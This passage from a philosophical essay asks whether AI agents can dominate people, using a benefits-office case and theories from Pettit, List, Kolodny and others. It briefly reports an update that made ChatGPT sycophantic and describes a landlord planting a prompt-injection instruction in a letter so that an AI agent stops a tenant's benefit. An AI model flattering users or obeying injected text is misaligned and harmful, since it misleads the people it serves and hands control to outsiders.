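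Chai and Railton describe a case of this kind. OpenAI withdrew a release of ChatGPT after a change apparently intended to make its replies more agreeable and supportive made them sycophantic and less useful. If the altered chatbot was pursuing a goal, it was not quite the one OpenAI intended. Even if it had no goal, the case shows that designers' intentions can be a poor guide to what their system will do.

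### Whether anything matters to the machine

The other way a desire can fail to be one's own is if one does not care whether it is satisfied. A chess program is not disappointed when it loses. Many people would say that it never wanted to win, and that words like "want" describe it only figuratively. They think that real wanting has to be felt.

Philosophers distinguish *phenomenal* consciousness, the felt quality of pains, pleasures and colours, from *access* consciousness, a system's ability to represent its own states and use them to guide its actions. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have the phenomenal kind, though they stress how little anyone understands it. They find access consciousness less contentious, since a program that builds a model of itself may have the beginnings of it. They also say that chatbots have no unified self and only simulate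 traits such as supportiveness.

List and Pettit's conditions for agency do not include feelings. As far as anyone can tell, a company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel. If an agent must have experiences of its own, then companies and states are not agents, and republicans can no longer say that companies and states dominate anyone. Requiring conscious members instead would count companies as agents and exclude programs, but someone would have to explain why feelings spread among ten thousand employees, many of whom may dislike what the company is doing, make its aims real. List thinks that a system can have goals and act on them without being conscious, but that a conscious AI system, which he regards as very hypothetical, might have a claim to moral consideration for its own sake.

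A more traditional argument leads to the same objection. On the standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it, an action is intentional because the agent's mental states and events cause it. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have mental states will conclude that programs never act intentionally. But the encyclopedia adds that beings incapable of intentional action still seem able to show genuine agency, so this conclusion would not quite establish that programs are not agents.

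We can reasonably think that a creature with feelings has a stake in the outcome that a program lacks, and that this stake is a large part of what we value in human agency. But it has less to do with why we fear a master, since slaves would still have to obey a slaveholder who felt nothing when he gave orders.

### What a language model's choices reveal

Most recent AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Dai shows how such a model might meet List and Pettit's conditions. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training, encode information about the world, and its internal activity encodes the current conversation. The user's instructions and any further training supply its motivation, and it acts by producing text. But the model meets the conditions a little too easily, because if any instruction counts as a motivational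 state, then a calculator is motivated to add whenever someone presses the plus key. Before crediting a model with a goal, we would want to see something that persists when the instructions change.

Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for a sign of this in how language models choose. They described pairs of possible outcomes and made each model pick the one it preferred. If a model has real preferences, its answers should be consistent. For example, it should not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale of value for each model, allowing for some randomness when two outcomes were close in value. The answers of larger and more capable models fitted such a scale better.

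Other work suggests caution about the method. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), tested whether language models have the stable cultural values that survey-style questions seem to reveal. The results varied considerably with the format of the questions. An apparent preference that depends on format may not be a preference, or it may be a weak one that the effect of the format obscures. People's survey answers also depend on wording, and we do not conclude that people want nothing, but we have a great deal of other evidence about what people want.

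Even perfectly consistent answers would not tell us what produced them. Chai and Railton note that behaviour usually fits many different combinations of beliefs and preferences, so we have to guess which one produced it. We have the same problem with other people, but their similar bodies and upbringing help us guess, and we lack that help with a machine. A model trained on human writing might also give consistent answers because the writing contains a consistent set of opinions.

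Bennett's unity condition suggests that forced choices can't show that a model has a goal, because the model only ever does one kind of thing, naming an option. However subtle the pattern of answers, this is the equivalent of the sea creature's tentacles. Evidence of a goal would have to come from a system that can act in various ways and that, when one way is blocked, finds another with the same result. Shea argues for a related requirement in *Representation and Agency*. If we call an AI system an agent because it really has inner representations of goals, and not merely because it behaves as though it did, we should also require some unity of purpose. A model that recommends thrift to one person and extravagance to another might calculate very well each time and still have no purpose that unites the two.

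A language model's answers may be the wrong place to look for an AI agent's purposes. A model by itself does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no record afterwards. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a memory, a continuing task, and tools that let it search, write and make payments. The resulting system may pursue an aim for weeks even if the model has no lasting preferences, just as a forgetful clerk can see a case through with a good file. Conversely, a model that ranks imagined outcomes consistently may have no means of bringing any of them about.

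### The three offices again

The fixed table of rules at the benefits office is not an agent on any of these accounts, except perhaps a generous reading of Dennett's. Its entries represent nothing about the woman until a computer looks them up, and it has no goals for how the world should be. If a payment fails to arrive, the table does not detect the failure or try to correct it. The rule "A single adult with this income receives this amount" fully describes what the table does. The officials who wrote the table had purposes, and a reader can learn about those purposes from it.

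The trained risk score is more complicated. It represents something, since a high score is supposed to indicate a likely fraud. The claims that receive high scores may share no feature that anyone could state, apart from their resemblance to past frauds, so the score partly meets Bennett's condition with respect to its inputs. It doesn't meet the condition with respect to its outputs, because the only result is that payment stops. Chai and Railton say that people do not usually regard systems that only predict or classify as agents. Connecting the score to the payment system gives it an effect on the world, but hardly a goal. If the woman's bank paid her by mistake after the cut-off, the score would not respond. Even a thermostat is closer to having a goal, since it keeps heating until the room is warm. The program did something like pursue a goal while it was adjusting its weights, but training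 ended before the woman's claim came in.

The AI agent does more, because it compares what it learns about the woman with what its task requires and chooses among several ways to close the gap. If her landlord ignores a letter, it may search the tax records, and if these are inconclusive, it may question her. These actions have little in common except that each may help to reveal an improper payment. An official who knows the task can predict that the system will establish the facts about her second bank account, but not how it will do so. This is the sort of pattern Bennett asks for, and the system seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions at least as well as the robot at its table.

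That verdict assumes the system works as described. A real one might look flexible in a demonstration but turn out to follow the same few steps whatever it found. The office could test this by cutting the system off from one of its usual sources of information, or by giving it a case in which suspending payment would plainly defeat the purpose. If the system did the same thing anyway, it would be more like the sea creature than the hunting animal.

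It also leaves open what the agent includes. The language model, the memory and the tools together may form one agent, or the whole office may be the agent, with the software as one part of it. Both could be true. Chai and Railton point out that an organised group can be made up of agents and be an agent itself, and List expects the boundary between human organisations and electronic systems to become harder to draw. The woman might therefore be dealing with two agents when her payments stop.

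For this third arrangement, defenders of the second premise can no longer defend it by claiming that AI systems are not agents, unless they say the same of companies. They can still say that the AI agent has no will, either because the office gave it its task and it cannot give that task up, or because it has no real choice about what to do once it has the data.

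## Choice and discretion in automated decisions

In his 1997 book, Pettit calls interference arbitrary when the agent can choose it or not at their pleasure, as a slaveholder can. An AI agent might have goals and still lack this power. One might say that once the agent at the benefits office has the woman's data, its program allows only one result, so it could not have spared her, just as a calculator could not have given a different sum. Her rent would then depend on the data and the program, not on anyone's pleasure.

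### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a machine could have a choice in the ordinary sense. He takes free will to consist of three capacities, and thinks that anything with all three has it:

1. intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires
2. alternative possibilities, meaning that it has more than one course of action to choose from
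3. causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does

The first capacity is much the same as agency in List and Pettit's account. List thinks that anything with the first capacity also has the second, because of how we explain what agents do. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could have picked any of several parties, and that she chose by comparing them in light of what she wanted. If the best explanation of why an AI agent questioned a landlord instead of suspending a payment has this form, we have to suppose that it could have suspended the payment.

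List tests for control by asking whether an agent would have acted differently without a certain belief or intention, and whether it would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. Suppose the AI agent suspends the woman's payments because it has concluded that she has undeclared savings. It controls the suspension if it would have kept paying her without that conclusion, and if it would still have suspended the payments had it reached the conclusion a day later or from a different bank's records. The exact pattern of numbers in the computer's memory explains the suspension less well than the conclusion does, since many slightly different patterns would have led to the same result.

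A chess computer seems to pass these tests, because it considers every legal move and picks the one that scores highest. List excludes it, along with the thermostat, because a fixed rule that turns each board position into the next describes it just as well. He attributes free will to a system only if treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so, and he leaves open whether any existing system meets this standard. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on language models and found that generative AI already has all three capacities.

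### Determinism in the code

Most computer programs are deterministic, so the machine's complete state at one moment fixes its state at the next. But List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it.

Suppose at noon the AI agent believes the woman's tenancy is doubtful and wants to stop improper payments. Many states of the computer's memory fit that description. The program always writes to the landlord again from one of them, C, and always suspends the payment from another, C\*. An engineer who knows the memory is in state C can rule out a suspension. But the description of the agent's beliefs and goals is compatible with both C and C\*, so both actions are possible at the level of beliefs and goals. For List, this is the level that matters when we ask what an agent can do.

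*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) objects that the agent never had the other option. It compares List's model to a video game in which the player seems able to reach either of two outcomes, but the code behind the current screen leads to only one. A player who learned this would rightly conclude that he had no alternative. By this reasoning, if the memory is in state C, the payment was never going to stop, and calling a suspension "possible" only reflects our ignorance of the memory. Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022), in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, similarly argue that if List's alternatives are just the futures an agent can't rule out, free will is an "epistemic illusion".

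List denies that he is relying on ignorance. In remarks quoted in *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (2019), a post on a critic's blog, Why Evolution Is True, he compares psychology to weather forecasting. Forecasters ignore individual air molecules because they are looking for larger patterns, and they would do so even if they knew where every molecule was. This is a good reason to leave detail out of an explanation, but it doesn't show that an event the detail rules out could have happened anyway. The critics seem to have the better of this exchange, particularly about software, because engineers can save a program's complete state, run it again from there, and watch it do the same thing every time, which nobody can do with a person.

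But their objection doesn't show that machines differ from masters. If the physical world is deterministic, the state of a slaveholder's brain at any given moment also leads to only one outcome. If this means he has no choice in the sense that matters, then nobody has ever dominated anyone. If it is enough that his treatment of the slave depends on what he wants and decides, then a program might meet the same standard. One could reply that human decisions, unlike those of computers, are exempt from determinism, but then whether slaveholders dominate slaves would depend on an unresolved question in physics and metaphysics.

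Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that the theories that best explain behaviour may commit us to believing that people choose between alternatives, but argues that such choices may not give people the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. This doubt affects the argument about domination only if a dominator must be morally responsible.

### The opaque risk score

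People sometimes say that a computer has a mind of its own when they can't tell what it will do or why. This confuses discretion with three other things:

- A process is *unpredictable* to people who cannot tell in advance what it will do.
- It is *opaque* to people who cannot tell why it did what it did, even afterwards.
- It is *random* if the same case can turn out differently and nothing about the case explains the difference.
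- A decision-maker has *discretion* if no rule or superior closes off a question, so that it has to settle the question itself.

A master has complete discretion even if his slave can predict his every move. List makes the same point with his own dislike of alcohol, which lets his friends predict that he will order a soft drink, although he is free to order wine. Nobody can predict which number a lottery machine will draw, but the machine has no discretion over who wins, and anyone can understand how it mixes the balls.

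Randomness doesn't create discretion either. Kokko argues in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* that List has not answered an old objection, that indeterminism is itself incompatible with free will. The objection matters here because language models usually pick their next word partly by chance. Given the same file, an AI agent could therefore write a letter one night and suspend the payment on another. If chance alone explains the difference, the woman has been unlucky, as she would be if the office had drawn her name at random.

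The trained risk score is opaque, but it involves no discretion. Suppose the woman scores 74 and the cut-off is 70. The engineers may be unable to explain why she scores 74, but if they enter her details again, they will get 74 again. The office's rule is to stop payment above 70, so her score determines the outcome. The program doesn't compare stopping the payment with continuing it, or consider telephoning her first. People used their discretion earlier, when they chose which past claims to train the program on and set the cut-off at 70 instead of 80. Training also fixed some things that nobody had thought about, such as how much a recent change of address should count, but this too happened before her claim came in.

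The formula's opacity still hurts the woman, because she can't dispute a reason that nobody can state. Whether it makes the office's power arbitrary depends on the definition. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) contrasts Lovett's view that power is arbitrary if it is unconstrained with Pettit's later view that it is arbitrary if the people subject to it don't control it. An office that always follows its formula is constrained, but the woman doesn't control the formula. The office's power over her could therefore be arbitrary on Pettit's view but not on Lovett's. The formula's opacity doesn't suggest on either view that it has a will.

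### The clerk and the vague law

The office has told its AI agent to stop improper payments. Suppose a payment is improper if the claimant lives with a partner, and the woman's boyfriend sleeps at her flat three nights a week. Neither the instruction nor the law specifies how many nights count as living together. The agent can stop the payment, continue it or ask more questions, but it can't avoid choosing, because even doing nothing determines whether she gets this month's rent.

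A human clerk with the same file would be in the same position. We would normally say that she has discretion, even though legislators wrote the law and the office gave her the job. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a weaker and a stronger kind of discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has the weaker kind, because he has to use his judgment but can get the answer wrong. If he is ordered to take any five men, he has the stronger kind, because he can choose whichever five he likes. The clerk's discretion is mostly the weaker kind, since she has to consider the law's purpose and may not stop a payment because she dislikes the boyfriend.

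Formally, the AI agent has no more discretion than the clerk. But if nobody checks their decisions, either can do as much harm by misreading the law as by ignoring it. The Federal Reserve has wide discretion but must answer for how it uses it. The claimant has reason to fear even narrow discretion if nobody has to answer for it in time to save her tenancy.

One might object that the language model inside the AI agent is also a fixed formula, so if the risk score has no discretion, neither does the agent.

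The difference is that when the office uses the score, the rule it has adopted is the formula and the cut-off, which together settle every case, but when it uses the agent, its rule is the instruction to stop improper payments, which does not settle the boyfriend's case. The model's formula explains how the agent settles that case, just as the clerk's brain explains how she does. The office could announce that its rule is "whatever the agent does", but saying the same about the clerk would only give her unlimited discretion.

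For the comparison with the clerk to hold, the agent must also weigh the options in light of its task. If it suspends payment whenever a second name appears at the address, it is just applying a crude rule of its own, which may be worse for the woman but is no more of a choice.

### Whose discretion it is

The people who designed and deployed the agent gave it its goal, which raises the question of whether the discretion is theirs. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, thinks that AI systems act only in collaboration with people, who initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. This is a good description of a chatbot that answers one question and stops. List replies that a system that needs a prompt may still make choices once active, just as a hibernating animal is an agent when it wakes up. He also imagines a military drone that has the long-term task of watching a coastline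 and that evaluates and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. The agent at the benefits office is more like the drone than the chatbot.

We can often tell who exercised discretion by asking who settled the question. If the engineers decided that a boyfriend who stays three nights a week counts as a partner, and trained the system accordingly, they used their own discretion and left none to the system. If they saw that the question was open and left it to the system, they delegated the decision, as the office does when it leaves a hard case to a clerk. The office is responsible for delegating, but it did not decide the woman's case.

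The engineers may also never have thought about boyfriends. In that case, if the risk score had stopped the payment, one could plausibly say that nobody decided anything and the suspension was an accident, like the effect of a misprint on a form. This is less plausible if the agent compared the boyfriend's lease with his tax address, considered asking him for an explanation, and suspended the payment because this seemed the surest way to prevent an improper payment.

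The minister and the agent can both have discretion over the same benefit. The minister can affect thousands of claimants by rewriting the instruction, while the agent's reading of one file affects one woman. The agent's discretion depends on when its superiors step in. If an official has to approve each suspension and actually examines the file, the agent only makes recommendations. If officials look at a case only after a complaint, the agent decides whether she can pay her rent in the meantime.

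*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, denies that such a system has free will. It says current AI systems have only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly. On this view, real free will would require a system to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which would in turn require conscious feelings. The critique also warns that developers will avoid responsibility by claiming that the system made the decision. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns who should answer for the suspension.

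It is harder to say whether an agent with fixed ends can choose. Martin Luther reportedly said he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther did have a choice, because he could have recanted if he had been prepared to abandon his values. An AI agent may be unable to abandon its task of stopping improper payments, in which case it has less freedom than Luther, and perhaps less than a master who can free his slave on a whim. But the woman only needs the agent to decide that three nights a week is not living together, and it can decide this either way without giving up its task.

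### Whether a system can change its mood

An AI agent's treatment of a claimant can change, as a kind master's mood can. Retraining, new instructions or what the agent reads may change it.

When engineers retrain a model, they alter its weights from outside. For the woman, this is more like a slave being sold to a new owner than a master's mood changing, and it leaves her exposed to whoever can retrain the system. But engineers don't always get the behaviour they want, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. If retraining unintentionally made the agent harsher towards people with boyfriends, her position would worsen without anyone at the office wanting to treat her differently.

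A new instruction from a manager is like a new order to a clerk. If the manager tells the agent to treat unanswered letters as refusals, and it does, this shows that the manager has power over claimants, not that the agent has a will of its own.

The closest thing to a change of mood comes from the agent's context, the text it reads when it acts, which includes its instructions, the claimant's records and its own earlier notes. Suppose the agent calls the woman, she doesn't pick up, and it notes that she is evasive. A week later it reads the note, treats a late bank statement as more evasion, and suspends her payments. The model's weights and instructions haven't changed, and neither have the wishes of the minister, the managers and the engineers. If the agent has a will at all, then in this case it meets Kolodny's test for having a power of its own, because only its attitude to her has changed.

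A decision-maker ought to respond to evidence, and the rules require the agent to consider a newly discovered bank account. But no rule says that a missed call is a sign of dishonesty. Inferring dishonesty from the call may only change the agent's beliefs, but a master who misreads a slave's expression also only changes his beliefs, and the slave still suffers for it.

An agent's context can also give outsiders power over its decisions. A landlord who wants the woman to leave could add a sentence to his letter instructing any AI system that reads it to stop her benefit. Engineers call this "prompt injection". If it works, the agent does what the landlord wants, and she has reason to fear him too.

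The office could prevent many of these changes by freezing the model, locking its instructions, screening incoming letters and deleting its notes after each case. A permanently well-disposed system would raise other questions, but freezing a system does not make it well disposed. The frozen system would still have to interpret "living with a partner", and the woman might not learn its interpretation until her payments stopped.

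## Whether a dominator must be open to blame

A claimant who loses her flat because a clerk misjudged her can be angry with the clerk, but it seems pointless to be angry with software. This contrast lies behind the third reason for thinking that a dominator must be an agent, which is that domination is a complaint and not just a misfortune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dominated people typically have cause for resentment. If so, perhaps a dominator has to be a *moral agent*, something that can understand moral reasons and answer for how it responds to them. An *intentional agent* needs only beliefs and goals that it acts on. The AI agent at the benefits office might be an intentional agent without being a moral one, which suggests the following argument:

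1. Anyone who is dominated has a complaint against the dominator.
2. A complaint can only be against something that is open to blame.
3. AI systems are not open to blame.
4. So AI systems do not dominate.

Republicans do not usually require a dominator to be open to blame. According to the encyclopedia, Lovett requires only a general ability to act intentionally on one's beliefs and desires. The encyclopedia also allows that people may resent the institutions that make domination possible rather than the dominator.

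### Complaints with nobody to blame

Pettit agrees that every injustice is a matter for complaint, but he thinks the complaint may be addressed to a bystander who could put things right, usually the state. A wife whose husband has legal power over her can complain to the state about its family law. He warns against a "moralistic temptation" to turn complaints into indictments, because he thinks politics should focus more on rebuilding institutions than on censuring wrongdoers.

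Suppose a kind master inherited his slaves in a country that forbids him to free them, and he campaigns against the law. It is hard to blame him for having his power, but he is still their master. So a person can dominate others without being at fault.

This example does not refute the argument. The second premise requires only that a dominator be the sort of thing we can blame, and the slaves could blame him if he ever used the whip. To test the premise, we need examples of powerful agents that we cannot blame for anything.

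### A child king, a guard dog and a company

A boy of six inherits an absolute throne. He has no regent, and his guards obey every order, so if he takes a dislike to the cook, he can send him to the dungeon. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, notes that a child may act freely and intentionally, but that we don't hold him responsible because he doesn't fully understand harm. The cook is still dominated in the republican sense, since he has to study the boy's moods and let him win at draughts. Hearing that the king is too young to be responsible wouldn't comfort the cook, because it means he can't count on the king's conscience either.

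The boy has power over the cook even though he relies on adult guards. Adult kings rely on guards too, and a change in the boy's wishes alone would be enough to send the cook to the dungeon. His power also doesn't depend on the fact that he is already learning to be a moral agent. An old king with severe dementia is not learning to be one, yet the cook would be no safer under him as long as the guards obeyed him.

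The example of a guard dog seems to support the view that a dominator must be open to blame. A kidnapper leaves a man in an unlocked room with a dog that attacks him if he tries to get out. The dog blocks the window if the man tries that instead of the door, and on some accounts it has goals. Yet most people would say that the kidnapper dominates the prisoner and that the dog is only his means of doing so.

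This may be because the kidnapper can call the dog off. Suppose the kidnapper dies and the dog stays. The prisoner saves it scraps of meat and moves slowly to avoid annoying it. Now it is less obvious that nothing dominates the prisoner. The dog can stop him from going where he likes, and arguably it knows that it can. Its small repertoire does not rule it out as a dominator on Pettit's account, since he thinks lifeguards with a short list of prepared responses could dominate beachgoers.

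Republicans who find a dominating dog absurd can point out that domination is a *social* power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates in "the sphere of interpersonal relations". The dog can't tell the prisoner what it wants from him, and he can't explain himself to it, but the boy king can give orders, listen to excuses and extract promises. Requiring a dominator to be capable of such exchanges would be stricter than requiring intentional agency but less strict than requiring moral agency. It would also explain why we judge the two cases differently. A requirement of moral agency can't explain this, because neither the boy nor the dog would meet it.

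The AI agent at the benefits office is more like the king than the dog in this respect. It demands documents from the claimant, warns her about deadlines, and accepts or rejects her explanations. It may even write about fairness, though it could do that without understanding why fairness matters.

Suppose a company owns every house in a small town and can evict tenants whenever it likes. Philosophers disagree about whether companies are responsible for what they do, but the tenants can know they have a master without settling that debate, because they would depend on the company's decisions just as much if no company were ever responsible. Since people do blame companies, the example is only indirect evidence about whether something that can't be blamed can dominate.

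These cases challenge the argument's first two premises. If a complaint means blame, the cook is a counterexample to the first premise, since he is dominated by a king he can't reasonably blame. If a complaint only means grounds for objecting to one's position, the second premise is false, because the cook has excellent grounds and can raise them with anyone able to appoint a regent.

### Why machines might be excused

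The third premise, that AI systems are not open to blame, can also be disputed. Some philosophers defend it by arguing that machines feel nothing, but Courtenage rejects this defence. Consciousness is not enough for responsibility, since we excuse children and people with dementia, who are conscious. It does not seem necessary either, since people boycott a company that poisons a river even though they know the company feels nothing.

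Courtenage proposes that an agent is responsible only if it controls what it does, aims at doing it, and knows what harm will follow. At first sight, a machine could meet these conditions much as a company does. It can rank the available actions, represent its goal, and have a concept of harm that engineers coded or that it learned from examples, just as a company has a policy against bribery.

Courtenage nevertheless concludes that companies can be responsible but today's machines cannot, because people design the machines and he thinks design works like covert manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer. In one version, X secretly blocks everything Y might do that would spare Z, but lets Y choose among the ways of hurting Z. Y may still be responsible, because Y may really want to hurt Z. In another version, X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of sparing Z. Courtenage would excuse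 Y here, because the intention to hurt Z is not really Y's own.

He thinks machines are always in this second position. Their designers determine what they seek and how they evaluate their options. If a machine rewrote its own code, it would still judge the changes by standards from its original design. Random choices would not free it either, since its designers would have built in the randomness and the instruction to follow it.

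Companies also have designers, the founders who write their charters. But a charter does not determine the values of the people who make up the company. Directors may adopt an environmental policy because they care about rivers, so the founders' design only partly controls the company. A machine has users and developers, but they are not parts of it as directors are parts of a company.

The comparison with manipulation works best when designers get what they planned. Courtenage argues that a design must control a machine because its makers would otherwise have no assurance that it would serve their goal. People who train language models often lack this assurance, as OpenAI discovered when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. If nobody intended a model to have a certain tendency, nobody manipulated it into having it. The absence of manipulation doesn't make the model responsible, but we hold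 people responsible even though they don't choose their genes or upbringing, so an origin outside the agent's control can't be a sufficient excuse.

Courtenage partly accepts this. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were weak enough, and gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how. He doesn't say how weak the design would have to be. An AI agent with an open-ended task lies somewhere between this robot and his standard example, a program that classifies faces, so it is hard to say whether the agent would be responsible on his account.

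Even if it does, the excuse only removes blame. Courtenage distinguishes intentional agency from control, and the manipulated Y is still an intentional agent. If someone brainwashed a landlord into hating his tenants and then disappeared, we might forgive the landlord, but his tenants would still be at his mercy.

We can also imagine the company in the small town gradually replacing its managers and directors with AI agents, until no person helps decide who is evicted. On Courtenage's account, the company would at some point stop being responsible. The tenants might notice no change, and it would be strange to tell them that they had just become free. Someone could reply that the tenants no longer have a master but now face a hazard. Kolodny's theory, on which the basic wrong is subordination, gives this reply some support.

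### Kolodny on social superiors

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that people have a claim not to stand below anyone else. He thinks we need this claim to make sense of familiar political ideas, including democracy and objections to paternalism and corruption.

As Pettit explains the theory, one person can rank below another in three ways: by being under the other's power, by having less power than the other over third parties, or by receiving less regard for no good reason. The difference must also show up in how the two relate to each other, either because the stronger party uses the power or welcomes having it, or because the weaker party responds with fear or gratitude. A difference in rank is objectionable only if nothing *tempers* it. It matters much less if it is brief, confined to a few situations or easy to escape.

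Replying to critics in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls concerns about domination "an unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, one with protection from invasion and one with social hierarchy. He restricts rank to natural persons, which fits the cases of the child king and the dog well, since the boy outranks the cook and the dog outranks nobody.

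Kolodny makes these points about people, so applying them to the benefits office is an inference. If a machine can't outrank anyone, the claimant still has a claim not to lose her income wrongly, and she can demand safeguards against errors. But she would have no further complaint about being under the machine.

The claimant may still have a complaint about the people behind the AI agent. Kolodny says that, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", our superiors are other people, not the state itself. Citizens can object to ranking below the officials who decide what the state does. Their objection loses its force if the officials act for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions, answer to the public, and give everyone an equal chance to influence them. By the same reasoning, the claimant could object to ranking below the minister and managers who decide how the AI agent works.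 Sparks and Jayaram, who generally welcome automation, consider whether social equality is sometimes a reason to leave decisions to human officials.

A machine could also help make some people inferior to others. Kolodny imagines a society in which drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to black ones. Refusing a lift does not seem to interfere with anyone's choices, but it leaves white people with a power that black people lack. An AI agent that was quicker to suspect claimants from one ethnic group could similarly lower their standing relative to other citizens, without itself being anyone's superior.

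### Pettit's reply

Pettit answered Kolodny in *Domination and Subordination*, his paper for a New York University colloquium in September 2026. He agrees that nobody can rank below a company or a state, but he denies that rank was slaves' main ground for complaint. Kolodny thinks words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person, while Pettit thinks they refer to power. For Pettit, a master is someone who has you at his mercy, and he comes to outrank you because everyone knows he has this power. Pettit admits that slavery and caste can't settle the dispute, since they are wrong in so many ways that both theories condemn them.

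Pettit's example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, separates the two complaints. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit supposes that Torvald has only goodwill towards her and even regrets having this power. He argues that if subordination were the problem, Torvald's attitude would be enough to solve it, but Nora would still be dominated until the law changed. This argument may underestimate Kolodny's theory, which also takes unequal regard into account. A law that treats wives as lesser persons could lower Nora's standing whatever her husband feels.

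If attitudes can create or remove subordination, someone will usually be to blame for it. Pettit objects that the weaker party may share the blame, for not being defiant enough. Domination can exist when nobody is at fault, so a republican has less reason than Kolodny to worry about whether a dominator is open to blame.

Pettit does not discuss AI in his paper. He does not mention moral understanding in his definition of an agent or in his requirement that a dominator be aware of its power. If an AI system meets both conditions, his theory seems to imply that it can dominate a claimant who can't blame it and does not rank below it. But he describes dominators as "individual or collective" agents, and he might not accept a machine as either.

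The two theories seem to disagree most clearly about an AI agent that has always paid the woman on time and is less likely than any clerk to make a mistake. On Kolodny's view, she has little left to object to in her relation to the machine, whereas on Pettit's she still lives by its permission if the machine has a will.

One way to choose between them is to look at how she has to behave. People who live by a river build walls and buy insurance, but the river gives them no reason to watch what they say. The woman may avoid mentioning her boyfriend, answer every message within the hour and thank the system for its patience, because her rent depends on its assessment of her. The cook behaves much the same way around the boy king. Kolodny could reply that she is only being careful, like the prisoner with the dog, but unlike the prisoner, she has to convince the system that she is honest.

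## AI as the instrument of owners and designers

Even if the AI agent at the benefits office has no will, the woman in the flat may still have a master. People bought the system, gave it its task and can switch it off. The instrument view makes two claims about such cases:

1. Any uncontrolled power that reaches her through the system belongs to the people or organisations that own, design or deploy it.
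2. The system has no such power of its own. It only transmits or enlarges theirs.

The philosopher Seth Lazar holds a similar view. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) allows that a person can have a social relation with a company or a bot. But he thinks that all such relations so far reduce to relations between people, because someone steers the company and someone designs or deploys the bot. He still calls algorithms the "agential dimension of computing", since they let a system detect changes around it and act on them, and he adds that relations with generative AI may one day not reduce in this way.

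Republicans who follow List and Pettit can't accept this reduction as it stands. If a company can hold views that none of its members holds, being under its power is more than being under the power of whoever runs it. A republican who favours the instrument view therefore has to accept that companies can be masters in their own right, and then explain why programs can't be.

The best argument for the instrument view is that the office had power over claimants before it bought any software, because it controlled their payments and they had no quick way to challenge it. The AI agent lets the office investigate every claimant every night instead of a few each month, which increases the office's power without transferring it to anyone else. The office also keeps whatever money the system saves and can withdraw the system at any time. This fits Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024), which describes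 "automatic authorities" as systems that some people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know and have, and what their options will be.

The view also explains how people can dominate others through technology that plainly has no will, such as satellites. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, recounts how Elon Musk let Ukraine use his company's satellites after Russia invaded in 2022, and later refused to turn them on for a planned attack. In her view, a country at war had come to depend on the wishes of one man.

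### Social media companies as dominators

The political theorist Ugur Aytac applies Pettit's theory to the companies that run Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In *Digital Domination* (2022), which predates the 2025 paper of the same name, Aytac argues that these companies dominate people as citizens by controlling how they take part in public debate.

Social media companies exercise power over users directly when they remove posts and suspend accounts. Their rules forbid hate speech, for instance, but people disagree about what counts, so the company's interpretation prevails. In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a non-profit group in Boston, after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. Users who dislike these decisions can leave, but they lose much of their audience because a few platforms hold most of the public's attention.

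Companies also have less obvious control through the algorithms that determine who sees what. A citizen can reason patiently with her opponents, confront them, or do some of each. An algorithm designed to keep people on the site tends to favour outrage, which makes patient reasoning slower and more unpleasant. Aytac objects that the company decides how difficult or unpleasant each option is, and citizens have no control over that decision. He thinks an algorithm with the opposite bias, which made it hard to find like-minded people, would dominate citizens for the same reason. He admits that researchers disagree about how far social media isolates people from opposing views, and that this second argument may apply only to some users.

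In Aytac's article as a whole, the dominators are the companies, although one endnote describes the algorithms themselves as dominating. Aytac chose Pettit's agent-centred theory because he regards the companies' powers as centralised and "under the intentional control of corporate bodies". The instrument view is persuasive here because a company that wants people to spend more time on its site can change the algorithm, measure the result and change it again. What users see depends on what the company wants, much as a slave's day depends on what the master wants.

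### Maas on the people who shape AI systems

Maas argues that AI systems create the same kind of relation in health care, finance, the courts and public administration, where it is harder to escape because people can manage without Facebook but not without the institutions that allocate medical care or child benefit. She distinguishes the people who *shape* a system (its developers and deployers) from those it *affects*.

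Maas uses Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of dependence to show that the first group has power over the second. One person depends on another if she has a goal, lacks the skill, resources or opportunity to reach it, and needs the other person to supply what is missing. The other person then has power over her because he can choose whether to let her reach the goal. Maas's example is a bank that uses a trained program to assess loan applications. An applicant needs the bank to approve her loan, and the bank relies on the program. What the program does depends on the people who designed it, chose its data and put it to use, so the applicant also depends on them through the program.

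We depend on bakers too, and they don't dominate us. Maas gives three reasons why dependence on the people behind an AI system turns into domination:

- They make the important decisions about it, and the people it affects have no say that they can enforce.
- Programs that learn from data are opaque and may do things that nobody built into them, so it is often unclear who should answer for a bad result.
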